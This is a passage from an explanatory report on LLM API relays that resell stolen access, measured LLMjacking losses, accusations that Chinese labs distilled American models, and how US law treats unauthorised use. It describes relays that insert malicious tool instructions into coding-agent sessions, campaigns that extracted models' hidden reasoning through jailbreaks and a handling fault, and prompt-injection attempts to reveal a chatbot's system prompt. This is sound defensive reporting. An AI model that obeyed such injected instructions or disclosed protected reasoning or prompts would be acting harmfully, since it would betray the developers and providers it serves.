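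A relay could pass the test while sending some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations, the researchers replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, and the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens per request than the official API did. The larger figure is roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers could check account balances at six relays, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. At one of them, the charge included the extra tokens, because the bill was based on a count that the relay controlled.

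The sample left out relays that accepted only cryptocurrency or had no English interface, so it provides little evidence about the Chinese transfer stations or sites that openly trade in stolen access.

### What a relay can read

Encryption protects customers' messages on the way to the relay, but the relay has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. It can then store or change anything in the request or the answer.

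A relay may pose a modest risk to someone typing a question into a chatbot, but much more data passes through it when a developer uses a coding agent. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists system prompts, parts of the developer's code, and the instructions that the model sends to tools on the developer's computer. An agent may carry out those instructions automatically, so if a relay changes one, the agent could install a malicious package with all the developer's permissions.

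The same paper cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 relays, in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool instructions and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. These rates make the risk low for a single purchase but serious for a company whose developers each choose their own relay.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers. The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues sent single, harmless requests and never ran the code that came back, so they could have missed an attack that begins only during a long session or when a password appears. Four relays did return tool instructions although the request had disabled tools, but this did not happen in the second round.

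A relay operator can keep a copy of customers' sessions without leaving any sign in the answers. Unit 42 warns that operators can search these sessions for sensitive data and use it against the customers later. A developer who buys cheap access may therefore expose the key to a more valuable account.

### Measured losses in 2026

By November 2026, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) had provided better evidence of what LLMjacking costs. It draws on investigations by Mandiant, the Google-owned company that helps organisations after break-ins. In individual incidents, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Some organisations' charges reached $1 million before they cut off the thieves' access.

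The thieves most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). One group, which Google calls UNC6993, also set up a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users. The portal sent visitors to the real AI service and asked them to copy a block of text from there and paste it into the portal. The text contained a token proving that the visitor had logged in, so the thieves didn't need a password or a second login code.

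Companies that don't use AI can also be victims. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the thieves turned on language model services that the organisation had never used. One attacker kept creating accounts and soon deleting them, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

The stolen keys often end up in relays, which Google's researchers call "LLM Mixers". One offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single company. The seller would need nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million. A business with so low a price would soon go bankrupt if it paid for its own usage, but the seller can profit from far fewer subscriptions because the victim pays.

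Unit 42 has also handled cases in which a relay began using exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names the victims, so some of their cases could be the same. The best-known figures measure different things:

| Source | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Brucato, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Calculated from prices and usage limits |
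| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Worst-case estimate |
| CrowdStrike, August 2026 | Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Count of requests |
| Google, November 2026 | Over $100,000 in one day | Charges in real incidents |
| Google, November 2026 | Up to $1 million in total | Charges at some organisations |
| Sugue, November 2026 | Over 500,000 calls in under eight hours | Count of requests in one case |

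The later $100,000 figure doesn't necessarily confirm the earlier one, because models, prices and usage limits all changed between 2024 and 2026. Converting the request counts into money would require knowing how long the requests were and which model answered them. The 200,000 requests reported by CrowdStrike, another security company, come to about 1,700 a second, compared with about 17 a second in the case Sugue describes. At either rate, a person would struggle to stop the theft by hand before it became expensive.

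Even the measured charges don't show what a typical victim loses, because companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 for serious incidents, and a business that lost $200 probably just changed its key. The final loss could also be lower than the charge if the provider forgives part of the bill, although Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

### How account owners can limit the damage

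An ordinary API key works until somebody revokes it, so account owners can make a stolen credential less useful by having it expire. If thieves spend $100,000 a day, a credential that lasts an hour would limit the loss to about $4,200. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-lasting keys with short-lived ones for this reason.

This works well when a developer has accidentally published a key, but much less well against an intruder who can create new ones. In some of Google's cases, the thieves had taken over accounts that could create keys. Requiring a second login code makes such accounts harder to take over, but it protects only the login, and a program that uses an API key normally doesn't have to enter a code.

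Narrow permissions help with both problems. The website in Sysdig's first case might have needed cloud storage, but if its credentials couldn't call a language model, the thieves would have had no model access to sell. Owners can also limit a key to one model or region. In Brucato's calculation, blocking three of the four regions cuts the worst case from $46,080 a day to $11,520. Owners can also accept requests only from the company's own network, so a relay running elsewhere can't use a stolen key.

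Spending caps are more dependable than alerts, because an alert works only if someone reads it and acts, and half a million calls can arrive overnight. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit by default and send the bill at the end of a billing period, so the company may have to set the cap itself. However, a thief who uses up the capped budget also shuts down the company's own application. Separate caps for each application would keep the others running.

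Thieves who control a privileged account can remove the caps and turn off the alerts. Owners need to restrict who can change these settings and treat an unexpected change as a sign of a break-in. Google's researchers give similar advice about language model services that someone turns on without permission. A company that doesn't use such services can treat even one request as suspicious.

People who run their own models should require a password and keep the server off the public internet where possible. A customer service chatbot has to be public, and Google found people getting such chatbots to write code for them, which is a minor form of stealing access. The chatbot's owner can still limit how much each visitor uses it.

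Larger organisations can also keep all their keys in a central gateway, so that developers never handle them. This makes unusual spending easier to spot and leaves fewer keys in code, but it makes the gateway a valuable target. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway program, that collected credentials from the computers where people installed them.

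## 2025 to 2026: Developers are accused of copying models through mass querying

According to Anthropic, some of the relays' customers were AI companies collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. In this adversarial distillation, a company trains a model with its own architecture and weights to give answers similar to the original's. Unlike the extraction experiments of 2016 and 2024, it recovers none of the original's weights.

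Between January 2025 and September 2026, American developers and officials accused six Chinese companies of copying models through mass querying. The accusers kept most of their evidence private, and researchers still disagree about how much the copying helped.

### From queries to training data

The word "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a small model learned to match all of a larger model's probabilities. If the larger model gives "rain" a 60% chance of being the next word, "snow" 30% and "sun" 10%, the smaller one learns all three figures. API customers usually see only the word the model chose. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, which is text written by a model.

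The stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. If the teacher answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The tokens to which the student assigned low probability add the most to this sum, so most of the learning happens where the student would have written something different.

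A company that wants its model to get better at repairing software first needs a large collection of broken programs, each with a test that shows whether a repair works. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that finding good tasks is often the hardest part, and that fine-tuning datasets have typically contained about a million prompts. The teacher model can also help create tasks. Anthropic says that the companies it investigated wanted either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of new tasks for their models to practise.

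The company then asks the teacher to repair each program, perhaps several times, runs the tests and discards the repairs that fail. If the teacher succeeds on 6,000 of 10,000 programs, the company has 6,000 worked examples without paying a programmer to write any. It then fine-tunes the student on these examples.

Most developers follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Ordinary software can check a sum or a repaired program, but not an essay. To score essays and similar work, the company can give the teacher a list of marking criteria and have it grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

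Grading a whole training run takes many queries. A student model that makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks needs 800,000 scores. Developers can use fewer queries by having the teacher model score a sample of the attempts, then training another model to imitate its scoring.

Developers also use strong models to clean and sort data they already have, not only to produce text for a student model to copy. They may use many tokens to get a few good ones. For this reason, Interconnects considers most distillation fairly harmless.

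### The value of hidden reasoning

A model learning to multiply can learn very little from being told that 17 × 24 = 408. It learns much more from the working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408), because the same steps work for other numbers. In a difficult programming task, the working can run to thousands of tokens and include several failed approaches, with the reasons for abandoning them.

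Lambert thinks a teacher model's answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them. Google's Gemini used to show its reasoning to users, and some early research on reasoning models relied on it. Google then began to hide it, probably because of distillation, according to Interconnects.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an experiment from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* in which student models learned coding and defensive security work. Students trained on the teacher's exact reasoning did better than students trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it justifies hiding the reasoning from customers who pay for it and may need it to check what an agent is doing.

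A company that can't get a model's hidden reasoning can ask the model to reconstruct it. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to explain, step by step, how it might have reached an answer it had already given. This produces a plausible explanation that may differ from the original reasoning, but developers can still train another model on it.

### Early suspicions about DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and DeepSeek had said that training V3, its base model, cost about $5.6 million. That month, according to *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using jailbreaks to obtain its models' hidden reasoning.

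DeepSeek's own paper gives some reason to doubt that the company copied OpenAI's reasoning. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone and no starting examples of reasoning, and the model still learned to work through problems in steps. However, the released R1 did start from a set of examples. R1-Zero therefore shows that DeepSeek could have managed without OpenAI's reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that R1 used it.

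When *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained answers generated by those models. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which is often cited as evidence of copying. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's outputs, which is probably right in many cases, but a model could also learn such phrases from the web.

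### Three reports in February 2026

A year later, three American developers described distillation campaigns within one month. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting outputs, according to the law and policy website Just Security. OpenAI also said that Chinese groups were trying to reproduce the whole process of training a model, including the tasks and grading as well as the answers.

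Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested to Google that the attackers were trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

Google's report named no company or country. It blamed businesses and researchers "all over the world". Google had seen no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* still counts the report as evidence against Chinese AI companies.

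Anthropic's report of 23 February was much more specific. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's 3.4 million also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had only about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total. It used Claude for reasoning and grading, and also asked for inoffensive versions of answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid censored subjects.

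Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It had compared IP addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. If the matches are as described, they are good evidence, because a stranger would have had to imitate those people carefully. But Anthropic published none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

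The case against MiniMax is probably the strongest. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could compare the traffic with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary software company would have less reason to move so much traffic at once, though it might also upgrade promptly.

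Anthropic says that the volume, repetition and narrow focus of MiniMax's prompts set them apart from normal use. That is convincing for thousands of nearly identical prompts across hundreds of accounts, but some of the 13 million exchanges may still have been everyday programming. Engineers at an AI company write a lot of ordinary software, and a coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day's work. American security agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its internal development.

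Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. It wrote that rapid progress at these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it measures how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, took up the accusations in a memorandum. He accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted that the copies could not match the originals' full abilities, but said their makers could sell them for less.

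Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July. A week later Kratsios alleged that the company had covertly distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Kratsios gave no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible.

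Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes other experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless".

Xian's dates are open to question because Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which leaves 36 days. That is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but a company could collect answers and use them in the last stages of training. MiniMax's quick change of target suggests that the collecting could start almost immediately. Lambert nevertheless thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning has to follow the first round of fine-tuning.

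On this evidence, Fable 5 is unlikely to explain much of K3's performance. But the timing doesn't show whether K3 benefited from older versions of Claude, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of copying in February.

### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six companies took billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

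Unlike the developers' reports, the advisory links particular American models to particular Chinese ones, such as GPT-4o to Kimi K2 and Fable 5 to Kimi K3. It also calls distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, which the agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They may have secret intelligence that supports this claim, but scale alone is weak evidence for it, because the campaigns were small compared with ordinary training datasets.

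The list for DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Here are the release dates of ten of them, alongside DeepSeek's own releases:

| Date | American models on the list | DeepSeek's releases |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
| December 2024 | | V3 |
| January 2025 | | R1 |
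| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| March 2025 | | V3 update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | R1 update |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | V3.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2 (experimental) |
| December 2025 | | V3.2 |

The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI model names. They could be the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, although the first could also be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

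Eight of the ten models in the table appeared after the first version of R1, so they can't have contributed to the release that caused the alarm in January 2025. They could have contributed to later versions, and the agencies may have meant the whole V3 and R1 families. Even then, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the middle of 2025, when the period given in the advisory ends. Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to the final V3.2.

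Other entries look careless too. The list for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, about three weeks after M2, so it could only have helped with a later update to M2.

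These errors make the advisory poor evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one, and those pairings were its main addition to the earlier reports. The errors don't refute the central accusation, because DeepSeek could have queried all the models listed for it at some point.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek states in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

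### OpenAI's account of its July campaign

*Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI first noticed a small amount of suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation.

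The users exploited a fault in the way OpenAI's models handled protected reasoning, and got the models to reproduce that reasoning as readable text. They did not break into OpenAI's systems or break its encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the fault, and says that other companies' models had the same weakness.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of it was connected. This does not support attributing all 16,000 requests to Moonshot. The shared method is also limited evidence that one operator was behind them all, because outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. OpenAI gave no technical basis for naming Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

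That is a reasonable motive, because publishing how investigators recognised the group would help the next group avoid detection. But readers still have to trust OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot. Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it used.

The campaign's busiest days came more than a week after Kimi K3's release, with only low-level activity before it. Any reasoning that Moonshot obtained in late July could have helped a later model, but not K3, which Kratsios had complained about on 22 July.

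### Exchanges converted into tokens

How much data sixteen million exchanges contain depends on their average length in tokens, which none of the reports gives. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would be reasonable for long coding sessions.

The table applies that assumption to all the campaigns with published counts. It compares the results with the 20 billion tokens that Lambert and colleagues used to fine-tune Olmo 3, a fully open American model, and the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported using to pretrain V3. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

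| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of fine-tuning set | Share of pretraining set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspects, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 0.16–0.4 billion | 0.8–2% | 0.001–0.003% |
| Unnamed group, Gemini | 100,000 | 1–2.5 billion | 5–13% | 0.01–0.02% |
| DeepSeek, Claude | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 8–19% | 0.01–0.03% |
| Moonshot, Claude | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 170–425% | 0.2–0.6% |
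| MiniMax, Claude | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 650–1,625% | 0.9–2.2% |

None of the companies could have pretrained a large model on this data alone, but Moonshot and MiniMax had plenty for fine-tuning. Interconnects says a dataset ten times as large as Olmo 3's would be very reasonable, and MiniMax's total is around that size. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's dataset is so small that it probably had a negligible effect, and a small team there may have collected it without most of the company knowing.

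DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would not cover the 800,000 scores in the earlier example, even if it had used all of them for grading. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or producing initial data for its own grader.

The amount of useful text could be much lower. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, so many of the tokens in 13 million exchanges would be repeats. If each exchange contained only 1,000 new tokens, the three companies together would have collected about 17 billion, slightly less than the Olmo 3 set. Filtering would reduce that further. But Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had detected, and the companies may have queried other American models as well.

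### How much copying explains

In early experiments described in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its accuracy, and had barely improved on tasks that the training data didn't cover. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary ones.

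The accused companies, by contrast, already have very large base models of their own. By the Interconnects estimate, the two largest campaigns yielded roughly 1,000 to 2,700 times as much text as the 2023 experiment used. The companies were also trying to get reasoning, while the 2023 models learned mainly from finished answers.

DeepSeek's own R1 paper reports that, for a fairly small model with an excellent teacher, this kind of training worked much better than trial and error. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce, including R1's full reasoning. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples.

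The student in that experiment was much weaker than its teacher. Sceptics argue that copying does far less for a company trying to build one of the best models, because reinforcement learning now provides most of the improvement. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, so a teacher's answers are of little direct use. The hard problems are building varied practice tasks, finding scoring methods that the model can't trick, and running the system efficiently. A company can't solve any of these by asking Claude questions. The author has no obvious reason to disparage distillation, since Zyphra uses it too.

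Lambert adds that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Several open projects struggled to improve their training data by switching to the most advanced models, and sometimes a smaller, unexpected model worked better. Adding a new teacher's answers to an existing mixture of training data can make the student worse. If a company needs months of experiments to make the stolen answers useful, those answers contribute less to its success than the accusers imply.

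But reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each task and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on any attempt. It will succeed at least once on only 0.16% of tasks, so it has almost nothing to learn from. If training on a few thousand copied examples raises its chance per attempt to 5%, it will succeed at least once on 56% of tasks, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to improve it further. The Zyphra researcher accepts that examples help here, but says that companies rarely lack a good starting model, and that they can get one more slowly by generating many attempts and training on the best.

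A recent experiment suggests that the importance of reinforcement learning may actually favour the copier, because a rough copy may be good enough for a company that can afford a lot of further training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that student models trained on approximate reasoning, which anyone could easily obtain from current APIs, improved as much as those trained on full hidden reasoning once both had further reinforcement learning. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's result, but OpenAI compared exact reasoning with summaries and used only light reinforcement learning afterwards.

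Copying therefore seems to matter most when a company enters a field in which it is far behind. Lambert's example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models have a large lead. Copying a few thousand good solutions could save a competitor months. In mathematics, a competitor has less need to copy any particular American model, because many models are already strong and some have open weights.

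MiniMax or Moonshot could measure the effect most directly by training the same model twice, with and without Claude's answers, but neither company has much reason to publish that comparison. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that permanently losing access would be a temporary setback, mainly for the independent companies. Large technology groups such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products.

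Even a temporary setback for competitors could be valuable to an American developer whose best model may lead the market for only a few months. The evidence supports the claim that some companies used distillation to save time and money, but not the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of what all six do. The evidence for the agencies' claim is particularly weak for DeepSeek, whose known use of Claude was small.

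### The accusers' own training data

The Zyphra researcher also objects to the moral tone of the debate. American developers spend billions of dollars on companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In the researcher's view, American companies distil from people, and Chinese companies distil from the American models and from each other because it is cheaper. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work if its developers lost access to Claude.

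The comparison is useful for estimating what a ban would achieve, but it is less persuasive as a defence. The experts agreed to the work and were paid for it, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

A better example for critics is American developers' use of books and web pages for pretraining, often without the writers' permission. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A company with that history is in a weak position to complain when others learn from its text without permission. But that history doesn't affect whether MiniMax opened thousands of accounts under false names.

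American developers also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, pretrained its Inkling model independently, then began fine-tuning it on text generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This was legal because K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit the equivalent. If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling may have indirectly learned something from Claude.

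## 2021 to 2026: Law and contract define unauthorised use

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude, it said they had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It had not announced any lawsuits by the next day, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). No American statute deals specifically with distillation, so a provider that wants to sue has to use laws that Congress wrote to address problems such as hacking and film piracy. How well those laws apply depends largely on how the copier got access.

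### Stolen credentials

A stolen API key is the easiest case, because the person using it has permission from neither the account owner nor the provider. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which Microsoft used against Storm-2139, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The Act covers almost every computer connected to the internet, as the judge noted in *Sandvig v. Sessions*.

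Other parts of the CFAA cover the resale business. One forbids trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, and another forbids using unauthorised access to obtain something of value by fraud. If the thief gains only the use of the computer, the fraud offence applies only when that use is worth more than $5,000 in a year. At Brucato's worst-case rate of $46,080 a day, a thief would pass that limit in about two hours and 40 minutes.

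A relay's customers are harder to prosecute, because a programmer who honestly believes that the relay pays for its accounts probably isn't intentionally using stolen access. The main obstacle to action against the thieves is finding them. Microsoft, for example, could name only four of its defendants.

### Permitted accounts and forbidden purposes

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. The majority held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Misusing information they are allowed to see is not enough.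 Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, as the Court called it, Van Buren had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he searched it for an improper purpose.

On this reading, a customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a rival model on the answers probably doesn't break the CFAA. The provider forbids that purpose, but it sells the same answers to any customer. The Court feared that the government's broader reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an employer's computer.

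In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts and policies can close a gate or only technical barriers can. A provider could therefore argue that its terms close the gate. That argument is weak for a rule that limits the purposes of use, because Van Buren broke that kind of rule and the Court still ruled in his favour. It is stronger for a rule that excludes a person altogether, such as a ban on customers in a particular country.

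In the other leading case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that hiQ had probably not acted without authorisation, because the pages didn't require a login. Inference APIs require a key, so the decision is of limited help to someone who queries them.

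hiQ lost in the end. Later in 2022, the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, and also accepted liability under the CFAA for the fake accounts. Because this was a settlement, it doesn't bind other courts.

### False names and revoked access

Courts have not settled whether lying to get an account makes the access unauthorised. The provider let the customer in, but might have refused had it known who the customer was. Just Security suggests that the CFAA may fit distillation through fraudulent accounts better than trade-secret law does. It also points out that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce charges against people in China.

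A provider has a stronger case once it has told someone to stop using its service. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts. It kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, and got around a technical block. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that this access was unauthorised even though Facebook's users had agreed to it, but added that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself. A relay that replaces every banned Claude account with a new one is in much the same position as Power.

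Amazon tried to extend this rule to AI agents by suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, relying on the *Power Ventures* decision and a cease-and-desist letter, as Mondaq reports. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling suggests that a user's consent may not be enough once the website has withdrawn permission.

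The Ninth Circuit first suspended the order, then ruled for Perplexity in August. It reasoned that the user's own device contacted Amazon, so Perplexity itself had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that this was a preliminary ruling on particular facts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the result may differ for an agent that communicates directly with another company's servers. Relays forward requests from their own servers, so the decision probably won't help them much.

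A provider that sues under the CFAA must usually also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Investigating thousands of fake accounts could easily cost that much. A rival's commercial gain probably doesn't count, because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the statute's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as damaged files.

### Providers' terms

A claim for breach of contract avoids most of these questions, because the provider only has to prove that the customer made a promise and broke it. The main providers' terms contained similar promises in late 2025:

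| Provider | Competing models | Reverse engineering | Regional access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commercial terms | No access "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models | No reverse engineering or duplication of the service | Supported countries only, and no companies more than half owned from unsupported regions such as China |
| OpenAI | No using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No attempts to discover the models' underlying components, except where the law overrides the ban | Supported countries only, which do not include China |
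| Google, Gemini API | No using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | No attempts to extract or replicate any component, including the weights | Listed regions only, which do not include mainland China |

It isn't always clear which models count as competitors. OpenAI's business terms let customers train models that sort or classify data for their own use, but it's less clear whether a hospital could train a small chatbot on GPT's answers. Some developers of open-weight models don't ban using outputs to train competing models. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that lets anyone distil it.

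A contract claim works only against someone who agreed to the terms, and this is its biggest difficulty. The account holder may be a relay or an invented person, and the company that trained on the model's answers may have bought them from somebody else. If that company is in China, an American judgment may be very hard to enforce. The provider also has to prove its losses, even though the copier may have paid for every token. Providers usually close the account instead, perhaps because that is much easier than suing.

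Copyright law can also block contract claims. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public web data. The judge held that X was trying to use its terms to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users, not X. European law gives website owners more freedom. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website owner may restrict the use of its data by contract even when neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects the data.

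### Trade secrets and the OpenEvidence lawsuits

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in the United States over attempts to extract the chatbot's system prompt by querying it. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are messages written to make the model reveal its instructions. It sued for theft of trade secrets, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protections, breach of contract and unfair competition.

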